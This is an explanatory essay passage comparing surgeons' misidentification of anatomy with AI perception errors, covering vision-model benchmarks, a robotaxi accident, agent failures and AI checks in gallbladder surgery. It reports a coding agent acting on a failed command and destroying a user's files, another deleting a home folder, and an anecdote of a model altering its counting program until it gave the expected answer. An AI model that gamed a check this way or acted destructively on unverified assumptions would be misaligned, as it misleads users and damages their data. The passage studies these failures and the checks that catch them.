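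A surgeon's doubt is still worth acting on, because no list of conditions covers everything that can go wrong, and an experienced surgeon may sense trouble before being able to name it. Surgeons can use both triggers if either one is enough to stop the operation, so a confident surgeon still stops when a condition isn't met.

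## Do AI systems misperceive in the same way?

AI systems make some mistakes that closely resemble surgical misidentification. Models that interpret images often report what an object normally looks like instead of what the image shows. Agents and a driverless car have also done harm by misjudging their surroundings and acting on the error. But the causes seem to differ. A surgeon can mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct because it looks like one at that moment, whereas models fail on images that most people find easy.

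### Seeing the familiar version

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five leading models of the time neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question correctly for a set of unaltered pictures, but only 17% correctly for the altered pictures. About 76% of their answers on the altered pictures would have been correct for the familiar version. When an animal had an extra leg, the models were right only 2% of the time.

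The altered pictures included optical illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two identical circles appear to differ in size because of the circles around them. The researchers also drew versions in which the two circles did differ. Across six illusions of this kind, the models correctly judged 78% of the original drawings but only 24% of the altered ones. People get a false impression from the drawing itself, whereas the models seem to have recognised the drawing and repeated the well-known answer.

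In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears, and gave the models four answers to choose from. On altered pictures, 77% of the wrong answers gave the familiar count. The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. In a third test, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also did much worse on altered pictures.

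| Who answered | Correct on normal pictures | Correct on altered pictures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models from 2025 | 100% | 17% | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | *Seeing What Is Actually There* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | *Seeing What Is Actually There* |
| 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% | Alzahrani and colleagues |
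| People, majority vote | 98.9% | 97.5% | Alzahrani and colleagues |

The human scores come from the majority answer of 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds, so one person would probably do worse. In the test by Vo and colleagues, people working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%. Alzahrani and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main comparison, although turning it on for four models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only about four percentage points.

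Some models do much better than others on the test by Vo and colleagues. ByteDance's *Seed2.0* announcement reports scores of 77.4% for its own Seed2.0 Pro, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 28% for GPT-5.2 and 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The error is therefore not inherent in how these models work, although a developer that knows the test can train a model for it.

Evidence on newer models is mostly informal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image tasks. Readers of AGI Friday reported that Claude Opus 5 correctly counted six digits on an altered hand, while another model, Sol, miscounted three times in a row until the user told it to count systematically.

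### The information is there

Models often seem to have the right information without using it. Vo and colleagues could read the correct number of legs with 95% accuracy from the output of the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. The error must then arise later, when the model combines the picture with what it has learned about animals.

Recognising the subject in a picture seems to trigger the familiar answer. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy hardly changed, so the name wasn't the cause. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by about four points. Vo and colleagues got a larger improvement, from 17% to 38%, by removing the background.

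This is the closest parallel to the surgeon, who recognises the cystic duct from an overall pattern and assumes the details fit it. But fat and adhesions hide some of those details from the surgeon, while the extra leg in these pictures is in plain view.

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models 16 worked examples before each question. For the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, accuracy rose by 27 points on altered pictures and by only three on normal ones. They conclude that the examples led the model to use an ability it already had, since learning the answer format should have helped equally with both kinds of picture. But accuracy on normal pictures was already so high that it had little room to rise, which weakens their argument.

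When the task was counting legs, the examples raised the model's accuracy by 29 points on altered pictures but lowered it by six on normal ones. Vo and colleagues had earlier found that examples did not help at all. The two teams used different models and different sets of examples, which may explain why their results differ.

### Answering without a picture

Models also describe pictures that nobody has given them. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them without attaching any pictures to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included the kind of instructions that researchers commonly use in tests, most models did so 90 to 100% of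 the time.

The invented findings could cause harm. When repeatedly asked to diagnose medical images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and its answers included heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload failed in a hospital's software, a doctor might receive a detailed report on an image the model never received.

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six standard tests of visual understanding with the pictures removed. On average, the models still achieved 70 to 80% of their normal scores by using clues in the questions and general knowledge. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has used the picture.

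A surgeon who misidentifies a duct has looked at one, but an AI system may report on something it never examined. That error is more like an operation note that records a critical view of safety the surgeon never obtained.

### Acting on a false picture

A wrong answer about a picture harms people only when someone acts on it. In two well-known accidents, an AI system went on to act as if its mistaken reading were correct.

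On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The engineering consultancy Exponent later reconstructed the crash second by second. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi's sensors had detected the first collision, and the taxi slowed slightly just before hitting her. She then fell, and Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of her body, except her legs, was out of view of the lidar, which uses lasers to detect objects. A wheel ran over her before the taxi stopped.

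Cruise confirmed that the taxi's software had classified the frontal impact as a side impact. Instead of staying where it was, the taxi pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived with injuries. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) adds that the taxi also misjudged its own location after the impact.

This accident combines two of the failures found in surgery. The taxi lost sight of most of the woman's body, much as inflamed tissue can hide a duct, and it mislabelled the collision it had detected. It had detected a pedestrian moments earlier, which was a reason to establish where she was before moving, although moving out of traffic may be sensible after a light knock from the side. Software may have no rule that uses such a sign, whereas a surgeon who proceeds despite one has to notice it and explain it away.

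In the second accident, in July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer. He asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Gemini correctly reported that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but Gemini issued the commands to move the files as if it had worked, and Gupta lost them.

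Gupta published a first-hand account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, under the username anuraag2601. In a message from the incident, Gemini wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the later commands as successful. A model's explanation after the event is a guess about what went wrong, not a record of its reasoning. What happened to the files is also uncertain. On Windows, moving a file to a nonexistent folder can rename the file instead, and the next file moved the same way can then overwrite it, which would explain the loss.

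Gemini seems to have treated its own command as proof that the folder existed. Similarly, the surgeon in Hugh's first case argued that a leak was unlikely because the cystic duct now had two clips on it.

A year later, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lost files while it was running GPT-5.6. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who had investigated a handful of these reports. According to Sottiaux, the model most often tried to make the computer treat a temporary folder as the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. It is unclear from this explanation whether the model mistook the real folder for the temporary one, which would be misidentification, or distinguished the two correctly but issued the wrong command, which would be a slip.

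### Does contrary evidence change the answer?

Telling a model to check its answer does little to correct these visual errors. In the workshop version of *Vision Language Models are Biased*, instructions to double-check or to rely only on the picture raised accuracy by about two points. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures had been altered and told them to count only what they saw, average accuracy on altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%.

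Models may also fail to look more closely when they could. Vo and colleagues gave one model, o4-mini, tools for cropping and enlarging the pictures. It used them on only 30% of the questions, and its overall accuracy rose from 23% to 25%. It was right more often on the questions where it spent longer using the tools. The researchers attribute the low use to overconfidence, although they measured the model's behavior, not its confidence. Surgeons who feel sure they have identified the right duct likewise see no reason to ask for an X-ray.

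Showing a model the evidence directly helps more, but not reliably. *Seeing What Is Actually There* describes an experiment in which models received the original picture alongside the altered one. Many did better, but they still often gave the familiar answer. When Vo and colleagues supplied examples of animals with an extra leg, some models questioned whether the examples were valid.

In an anecdote from an online forum, a user gave GPT-5 a picture of a five-legged dog, and the model wrote a program to count the places where feet met grass. When the program found five, GPT-5 called this a bug and adjusted the program until it found four. This resembles the surgeon who saw dye flow only downwards and said this happened all the time. But we can't tell from one user's story how often models do this.

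Other experiments test whether models find errors better in someone else's work than in their own. From 2023, researchers had some success improving models' answers by having the models criticise and revise their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Models often corrected the error in the user's message but missed it in their own output, a failure the paper calls the self-correction blind spot. Its rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

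*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut this by 89.3%, to about 7%. The models could evidently recognise the error but did not look for it unprompted. One suggested reason is that their training data contained few examples of writers stopping to correct a mistake.

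This demonstration is cleaner than anything in the surgical evidence, because nobody has shown surgeons the same mistake once as their own and once as a colleague's. But the errors were in text, not perception. "Wait" may work because it makes the model reread an argument that contains a visible mistake, whereas a model that has miscounted the legs in a picture may look again and get the same count. None of these experiments tested an agent that met signs contradicting its belief one at a time during a long task, as the surgeon in Hugh's first case did over four days.

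### How sure is the model?

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value of p.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident in rare cases. Suppose a model is right on 91.6% of normal pictures and 49.5% of altered ones, the averages that Alzahrani and colleagues found. If one picture in 100 is altered, its overall accuracy is 91.2%. A model that reports 91% confidence every time is then almost perfectly calibrated, yet it is right on only about half of the altered pictures. Similarly, a surgeon who is 99.7% sure of every duct would be calibrated if three identifications in 1,000 were wrong, but would be just as sure in those three operations as in the others.

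To decide when to stop, an agent needs a certainty score that is lower when its answer is wrong. Researchers evaluate such scores with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower score than a randomly chosen right one. A score that separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has 0.5.

*VLM-UQBench* (2026) applied this measure to questions that models had first answered correctly. The researchers altered the picture, the wording or both, and checked whether changes in various uncertainty scores identified the answers that became wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median AUROC was about 0.62, only a little better than chance (0.50). For Gemini 3.8 Flash it was 0.66, but 80% of that model's newly wrong answers had hit the length limit. Without those, its AUROC was 0.50.

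A simpler test is whether a model reports that it can't read something. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred labels in scientific charts so that nobody could work out the missing words. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases. In one chart, it replaced the blurred label "Academic Funding" with "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem in 71% of cases. The two models described undamaged charts almost equally well, so a model that reads pictures well may still fail to report when it can't read one.

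A model could notice that a label is blurred, just as a surgeon could notice that inflamed tissue is hiding a duct. Admitting that something is obscured is easier than doubting a duct or a leg count that seems clear, so a model that always reported blurred labels could still miscount a dog's legs.

There is no comparable measurement of how confident surgeons are in each identification. The nearest parallel is the Tel Aviv audit, where a surgeon's report of the critical view was also only slightly better than no information.

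### How AI systems differ from surgeons

Developers can rerun an AI system's mistake with the same picture, question and settings, then change one detail and see whether the answer changes. Alzahrani and colleagues collected more than 17,000 answers this way, using pairs of pictures that differed in only one part. Way and colleagues studied 252 operations, no two alike, and could not repeat any of them with the gallbladder pulled in a different direction.

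Researchers can also look inside a model whose developer has published its network. Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention, which determines how much each part of a picture influences the answer, in two such models. Attention to the counted parts was 20 to 35% higher when the models answered correctly than when they answered wrongly. Way and colleagues had no such measurement for their surgeons. Even in a model, finding information inside the network doesn't prove that the answer depended on it.

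A developer can run millions of staged tests, including dangerous ones that no hospital could try on patients, but the usefulness of the results depends on how well the tests match real use. The pictures of four-eared rabbits came from an image generator, and a model that assumes rabbits have two ears will almost never be wrong about a real one. An error rate of 50% on these pictures is very weak evidence of how often a robot would cut the wrong cable.

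Developers can also give an agent new senses. A sensor under a driverless car, for instance, might detect a trapped person. Surgeons have gained new ways of seeing too, such as X-rays and fluorescent dye, but each surgeon has to learn to interpret them. A developer can send an improved model to every user at once, although a new fault would spread just as quickly. As an example of improvement, ByteDance's score on the test by Vo and colleagues rose from 62% with Seed1.8 to 77.4% with Seed2.0 Pro.

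Copies of a model are poor at checking one another for the same reason. Suppose a model mislabels 10% of pictures. Five checkers with that error rate but independent errors would all mislabel about one picture in 100,000. But if the model mislabels the same 8% of pictures every time and its other errors are random, five copies will all mislabel that 8%, and their agreement will make the errors look verified.

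Using models from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. The five models that Vo and colleagues tested came from three companies, yet each gave the familiar answer between 74% and 77% of the time. The later scores vary much more, so some pairs of models might now check each other better. Surgeons trained in the same way can also share mistakes, though no surgeon is an exact copy of another.

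No published study seems to compare surgical misidentification directly with errors in AI perception. Alzahrani and colleagues come closest to comparing models with humans, likening the models' answers to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. Their human volunteers also had only a few seconds, yet their majority answer was almost always right. A fairer comparison with surgery would give surgeons and models pictures that also mislead people, such as video stills from before a wrong cut.

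## Can machine vision check the anatomy before the cut?

Researchers have trained AI systems to judge the critical view of safety from the operating video, which could give surgeons a check that doesn't depend on how sure they feel. The best systems recognise its three conditions far better than chance, but none is reliable enough to authorise a cut. In a November 2026 test, a panel of surgeons rejected as inadequate about half the views that a system confirmed.

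### What the systems show the surgeon

Some systems label the anatomy by drawing a box around a structure or colouring it in. Researchers often score the colouring by overlap, which is the area marked by both the system and an expert, divided by the area marked by either. *CasCVS-Net* (Toh, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports an average overlap of 47% across everything its system labels, but only 15% for the hepatocystic triangle and the cystic plate, the areas that two of the three conditions concern.

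Other systems colour tissue as safe or dangerous to dissect. Cosma and colleagues describe one called GoNoGoNet, which classified 92% of the picture correctly on new videos but found only 52% of the safe zone. The first figure is probably high because much of the picture is easy background. Researchers also ran the system on recordings of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Surgeons in the injury group had worked outside the safe zone more often, but some of the movements that caused an injury were inside it, so a surgeon who stayed within the zone could still have damaged the duct.

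The output closest to a checkpoint is a verdict on whether each condition of the critical view is met, usually given as a probability that the system updates as the video runs. *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment* (Xu, Luo and Chen, 2026) describes a system that also writes an explanation. A surgeon rated 30 of the explanations and found most clinically reasonable. But the team created the training examples by giving another model, Gemini 3 Pro, the correct verdicts and having it write reasoning that led to them. A system trained this way may learn to write a convincing explanation for whatever verdict it reaches, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

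### The SAGES challenge

SAGES, an American surgical society, organised a competition in 2024 to compare such systems on the same videos. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, which cover 1,000 gallbladder removals from 54 institutions in 24 countries. For each operation, the systems received the 90 seconds of video before the surgeon placed the first clip on the cystic duct or artery. The organisers left out operations in which the surgeon switched to a bailout procedure, so many of the hardest cases are missing.

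Three surgeons rated each video independently. They came from a pool of 20 who had passed an exam requiring at least 75% agreement with expert ratings. Of the 67 people who reached the exam, 27 passed. The raters judged each condition every five seconds and again for the whole video, and stated their confidence from 0 to 1. Their confidence averaged 0.64 for the 700 training videos and 0.58 for the 300 test videos.

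Thirteen teams entered. Their systems could use only the current and earlier frames, as they would have to during an operation. The table compares the best entries with an existing system that the organisers retrained on the same videos.

| Measure | Existing system | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the conditions (mean average precision, higher is better) | 59.1 | 69.1 |
| The same score on the hardest kinds of video, excluding extreme outliers | 50.6 | 59.1 |
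| Error in the stated probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.124 | 0.022 |

A different team scored best on each measure. The drop from 69.1 to 59.1 matters for hospitals because the second score covers groups of videos that differ in country, camera maker or surgical equipment. If a hospital's videos resemble a difficult group, the system would perform worse there than the 69.1 score suggests.

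Newer systems score about the same on Endoscapes, a separate set of 201 videos. Xu and colleagues' system scored 68.1, and Toh and colleagues' scored 67.2. The videos and raters differ from those in the SAGES challenge, so these scores don't show which system is best.

### What a score of 69 means

To calculate average precision, researchers rank all the frames from highest to lowest by the system's confidence that a condition is met. At each frame that actually meets the condition, they calculate precision, the share of frames up to that point in the ranking that meet it. They then average these values.

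Suppose two frames out of five meet the condition, and the system ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first of these frames and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. Mean average precision is the mean over the three conditions, often multiplied by 100. A random ranking would score roughly the share of frames that meet the condition, which is between 12% and 24% in the SAGES data, so 69 is a good score by comparison.

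This measure depends only on how the system ranks the frames, so it doesn't settle whether to cut. Someone still has to choose how high the system's score must be before it confirms a view, and the same ranking can produce many wrong confirmations or few, depending on that choice. The measure also treats each condition separately, whereas a surgeon needs all three at once.

SAGES's *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) gives a more impressive number, about 96% "concordance" with experts for the winning team, but doesn't explain how SAGES calculated it. High agreement is easy to reach on these videos because each condition is unmet in most frames. A program that always answered "not met" would be right on 76 to 88% of frames, depending on the condition. The accuracies of about 86 to 92% that Alapatt and colleagues report for the competing systems are therefore much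 less impressive than they sound.

Alapatt and colleagues also conclude that the systems are approaching expert level. They base this partly on a comparison with an imaginary expert who takes the minority side every time the three raters disagree. The five best systems easily beat this expert, but no real surgeon would be in the minority every time. A fairer comparison would score each real rater against the other raters on the same video.

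### When the experts disagree

Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, found that at least one of the three SAGES raters judged all three conditions met in 441 of the 1,000 videos, but all three raters did so in only 128. The official labels use the majority vote on each condition, which makes the view adequate in 267 videos.

This disagreement limits what any system can learn and what any test can show. If the system confirms a view that two raters rejected and one accepted, the test counts an error, but three other surgeons might have passed the same video. Cosma and colleagues describe a system whose outlines of the cystic duct and artery overlapped with the experts' by 65%, while two experts' outlines overlapped with each other by only 70%. Above 70%, a higher score may just mean that the system has learned one expert's habits.

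Some datasets have labels that don't show how much raters disagree. For *Cholec80-CVS*, Ríos, Molina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) had pairs of one surgeon and one trainee score each condition from 0 to 2, and counted a total of at least 5 out of 6 as a pass. A view can therefore pass with one condition only partly met. Each pair rated a different half of the 80 videos, and all four raters discussed a video only when a pair was unsure. The labels therefore don't show how often the other pair would have reached a different verdict.

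### How an average limit hides errors

Xiang and colleagues studied systems that must decide whether to confirm a view. When a video fails by the official labels, they call it disputed if one of its three raters passed it and clear if none did. In the training data, 135 of the 495 failing videos (27%) were disputed.

Developers usually choose a threshold that keeps false confirmations below some average limit, such as 10% of all failing videos. The overall rate combines the two groups:

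overall rate = 0.27 × disputed rate + 0.73 × clear rate

In a set of 1,000 failing videos, 270 disputed and 730 clear, a 10% limit allows 100 false confirmations. If the system wrongly confirms 6% of the clear videos, or about 44, it can wrongly confirm 56 of the disputed ones, an error rate of 21%. A better system might wrongly confirm only 3% of the clear videos, or about 22. If the developer then lowers the threshold until the overall rate is 10% again, 78 errors fall on disputed videos, and their error rate rises to 29%.

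The better system makes more mistakes on disputed videos because it ranks the clear failures lower, so disputed videos make up a larger share of those ranked just below the adequate views. Xiang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model of how experts vote, this happens whenever one system is a less noisy version of another and both have the same overall limit. A developer could avoid the extra mistakes by keeping the old threshold and accepting fewer confirmations of adequate views.

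The evidence that real systems follow this pattern is weaker. Among 11 systems the team compared on the training videos, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, but the margin of error was just wide enough to include no relationship. On the test videos, the less accurate of two systems wrongly confirmed 12, while the more accurate one wrongly confirmed 8. The mathematics applies to noisier and cleaner versions of the same judgement, and two separately designed systems may differ in other ways.

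### A stricter rule and its cost

The team's alternative, "certified confirmation", limits how often the system confirms a failing video, both overall and separately for disputed videos and for videos from particular countries and camera makers. It also limits how often the system confirms an adequate view before most raters could see that the conditions were met.

The program starts with a threshold so strict that the system confirms almost nothing, then lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the errors in every group and calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true rate were 10%. When this probability rises above 10% for any group, the program returns to the previous threshold. For the 135 disputed videos, it can accept at most eight errors, or about 6%, because a system with a true error rate above the limit could too easily produce a higher count.

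Such guarantees are difficult for small groups because, even with no errors, a group needs at least 22 videos to support a 10% limit and 230 to support a 1% limit. The SAGES training set therefore has too few disputed videos for a 1% limit. Xiang and colleagues themselves call 10% lax for a check before clipping.

They fixed the thresholds, code and analysis plan before downloading the labels for the 300 test videos, then ran the test once. This prevented them from adjusting the method to fit the labels, though no outside party recorded when they locked the files.

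| Result on the test videos | Ordinary threshold | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate views confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Adequate views confirmed too early | 7 of 62 | 2 of 62 |
| Disputed videos wrongly confirmed | 8 of 39 (21%) | 2 of 39 (5%) |
| Clear failures wrongly confirmed | 17 of 199 (9%) | 5 of 199 (3%) |
| Confirmations of an adequate view, early or on time | 29 of 54 (54%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

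The ordinary threshold's error rate was close to its 10% limit overall, with 25 errors in 238 failing videos, but about double that on the disputed ones. The stricter rule made two errors in 39, which looks much better, although its true error rate could be as high as 15%.

The stricter rule removed 72% of both the wrong and the correct confirmations, so on this test the remaining confirmations were no more likely to be correct. On the training videos, however, 79% of its confirmations were correct, compared with 68% under the ordinary threshold. The difference between the test and training results may be due to chance or to the smaller share of adequate views in the test set.

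A stronger recognition system might confirm more of the adequate views. The one in this test had a mean average precision of about 57 in development, well below the best SAGES entry. Under the team's model, a system that perfectly predicted how the whole pool of experts would vote could confirm about two thirds of adequate views within the same limit for disputed videos. But three votes per video are too few to estimate this share precisely, and the test votes are compatible with anything from 39% to 81%.

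### How far the guarantee reaches

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the videos used to set the threshold and the videos the system later processes are drawn independently from the same population. It also assumes that the recognition system learned nothing from the labels used to set the threshold. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their system breaks these assumptions. They trained five versions of it on overlapping parts of the same 700 videos they used to set the threshold. Videos from the same hospital also resemble one another, so they are not fully independent. The test set had a smaller share of adequate views than the training set (21% against 29%), and fewer of its failures were disputed.

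The team therefore tested the rule by leaving out each country or camera maker in turn when setting the threshold, then applying the rule to the disputed videos from the group left out. The stricter rule wrongly confirmed about 5% of them and the ordinary one 21%. On the test set, however, the stricter rule wrongly confirmed 5 of 36 failing videos from one camera maker, or 14%. That could be chance, but a hospital with those cameras would have reason to test the system on its own videos first.

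All three researchers are affiliated with Xiangshu MedTech, a company in Hangzhou, but declare no competing interests. The affiliation is worth knowing about, even though they report that the check misses nine out of ten adequate views, which does not flatter it.

Xiang and colleagues may have misidentified the conditions missing from the eight disputed videos that the ordinary threshold confirmed. They write that five lacked the two-structure condition and three lacked a cleared triangle, and they present this as a sign that the errors are dangerous. But they number the three conditions in a different order from the SAGES data. If they applied their own numbering to the original labels, five videos lacked a freed lower gallbladder and three lacked the two-structure condition. This reading fits the data better, because raters found the cleared triangle met more often than the other two conditions.

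These systems are built to match experts' ratings, not to predict injury, and no dataset of this kind records which patients were injured. Way and colleagues attributed 97% of the injuries they studied to illusion and did not test the critical view, but Alapatt and colleagues cite them for the claim that a properly achieved critical view is known to prevent over 97% of major injuries. A system that agreed perfectly with the raters would make the critical view more consistent, but its effect on injuries would be as uncertain as the critical view's.

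### Tests with surgeons

Of the 39 studies of vision systems that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 used only recorded data from the developers' own collection. Six tried a system during live operations, and one followed a system after hospitals had started using it. None randomly assigned live operations to have AI advice or not, so nobody knows whether such advice makes surgeons more likely to dissect further, pause or choose a bailout procedure.

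Two of the live studies each tested a system's assessment of the critical view in 40 planned operations. In one, the system found the view in every operation, as did three surgeons who did not know its results. Because there were no inadequate views, the study didn't test whether the system would withhold confirmation when it should. In the other, the system agreed with the surgeon on 33 of 34 adequate views and all six inadequate ones. Six out of six is compatible with a system that wrongly confirms more than a third of inadequate views. The comparison also relied on the operating surgeon's own report, and at the Tel Aviv hospital such reports were a poor guide to whether the view had been achieved.

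Experiments with recorded operations show that advice can change surgeons' decisions. In one, labels on the anatomy changed 26.9% of answers, and reviewers judged 70% of the changed answers safer. In a randomised pilot experiment, a system that marked danger zones raised the share of correct choices about where to cut from 58% to 90%. Surgeons watching a video have time to consider the advice and no patient at risk, so the effect in an operating room could be smaller or larger.

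The best evidence that AI improves surgery comes from feedback given after the operation. In a randomised trial with 18 surgeons from 10 hospitals, AI-supported coaching improved surgeons' technique and helped them achieve the critical view more often. The SurgSmart system later scored operations at three hospitals, and 15 of 18 surgeons improved, although that study had no comparison group. Because the feedback comes after the operation, a wrong score can misdirect a surgeon's training but can't cause a mistaken cut in that patient.

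In the Tel Aviv audit, AI review of the 279 videos identified the critical view better than the surgeons' notes did, with an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. A hospital could similarly use such a system to choose which videos an expert should watch.

### When a wrong confirmation strengthens a wrong belief

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It is especially dangerous in misidentification because the surgeon already believes the duct is the right one. The surgeon in Hugh's first case dismissed an abnormal X-ray and a bile leak. A message confirming the critical view would have given the surgeon another reason to dismiss them.

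Cosma and colleagues found that studies of live use had not fully measured automation bias. Among the studies they review, the experiment with anatomy labels comes closest. If 26.9% of answers changed and 30% of those changes were not judged safer, the labels changed about 8% of all answers without a safety benefit. Some of these changes may have been harmless.

A vision system is also less independent of the surgeon than it seems. It works from the same picture, distorted by the same pulling and dissection, and it was trained on other surgeons' judgments of similar pictures. It has had almost no chance to learn what a misidentified duct looks like, because at a rate of 0.3%, 1,000 operations would include about three major injuries, and the SAGES labels don't identify them. A low rate of false confirmations on ordinary incomplete views therefore doesn't show how the system would perform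 when the surgeon is about to cut the wrong duct.

Cosma and colleagues recommend that systems avoid any "green light" that seems to permit a cut. A system could instead prompt the surgeon to look again, and show nothing when the picture is too poor to judge. The surgeon should also be able to hide the display. They want surgeons' training to include examples of the system's mistakes, so that surgeons learn when not to trust it.

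Using the system only for warnings would reduce the harm from a wrong confirmation, but the warnings have to be informative. Under the stricter rule, Xiang and colleagues' system withheld confirmation in 285 of the 300 test videos. The view was inadequate in 81% of those 285 and in 79% of all 300, so a surgeon would learn almost nothing from the lack of a confirmation. Surgeons who got the same warning in 19 of 20 operations would probably soon ignore it.

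The team also tried warnings that name the missing condition. These raised a false alarm in 6 to 9% of videos where the condition was met, but caught only 43 to 57% of missing conditions. The system flagged every missing condition in only 15% of disputed videos. A surgeon who took the absence of a warning as approval would often be wrong.

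## How can an agent detect that its picture of the world is wrong?

An agent can test its world model only by comparing it with something the model did not produce, such as a new sensor reading or another system's records. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control computers and robots, calls for both evidence of what happened after an action and an independently specified account of what should have happened. If both come from the same mistaken belief, they will match and the agent will not detect the error.

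| Method | What it uses | Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prediction with observation | A forecast of an action's result and a sensor reading afterwards | Do they differ by more than the usual error? | A mistake that leads to the same forecast as the truth |
| Reading state back | A fresh query to a file system, database or device | Did the change happen? | The right change made to the wrong object |
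| Disagreement among models | Answers from two or more models | Do the answers differ? | Mistakes the models share |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | The network's internal response to an input | Is it unlike the responses to training examples? | A familiar-looking scene that the agent misreads |
| Second sensor or viewpoint | Two readings of the same object | Are the readings compatible? | Errors smaller than the sensors' normal disagreement, or common to both |
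| Asking the model how sure it is | Its stated confidence | Is it below a set limit? | Confident mistakes |

### Predicting what an action will do

*ProCut* (2026) describes a robot that predicts the line each cut will leave in a piece of tissue, looks at the result, and adjusts its next cut if the two differ. In ten trials on chicken skin, the robot succeeded outright in five and recovered from an error in two. This check depends on the robot reading the image correctly. Two trials failed because the software outlined the tissue wrongly in the camera image, and one because the robot misjudged the state of the cut.

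Checking the result of an action seems to help more than repeating the action. In *Feedback Matters* (2025), robots dissected a thin layer off a silicone model. Repeating the cut three times without looking helped only slightly, but looking for tissue that was still attached and cutting there gave much cleaner results.

Both robots check a cut after making it, which is too late if they have cut a bile duct. Before an irreversible step, an agent needs a harmless test that can distinguish between the two interpretations, like the voltage test in the cable example. Pulling on the gallbladder would not distinguish the ducts, since either can move with it.

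### Reading state back in software

Software agents can often check their work more easily than robots can. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a separate check after every action, with three possible results: the intended change happened, it did not happen, or the check is inconclusive. The third result matters because some systems take time to show a change, and an agent that mistakes the delay for a failure may repeat the action. The check only reads, so the agent can safely run it many times. However, an incomplete check can still pass a half-finished job.

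*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use a mouse and keyboard. The agent names the window it wants to type in, and the software sends the keystrokes only if it can bring that window to the front. Otherwise, it reports a failure. After a successful action, the agent receives a new screenshot of the window. When the agent saves a file, the software reads the file back from the disk.

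*StateMirror* (2026) checks a coding agent's command before it runs. It identifies the conditions the command depends on, such as the existence of a file or the current folder, and tests each one on the live system without changing anything. A check like this would probably have stopped Gemini CLI from moving Gupta's files into a folder that didn't exist.

Checking assumptions would not necessarily have saved the customer database in the earlier example, because an assumption such as "this table exists" would have passed. A read-back after the deletion would only have confirmed that the tables were gone. To catch the mistake, the agent would have needed to compare the server's identifier with the one the engineer supplied.

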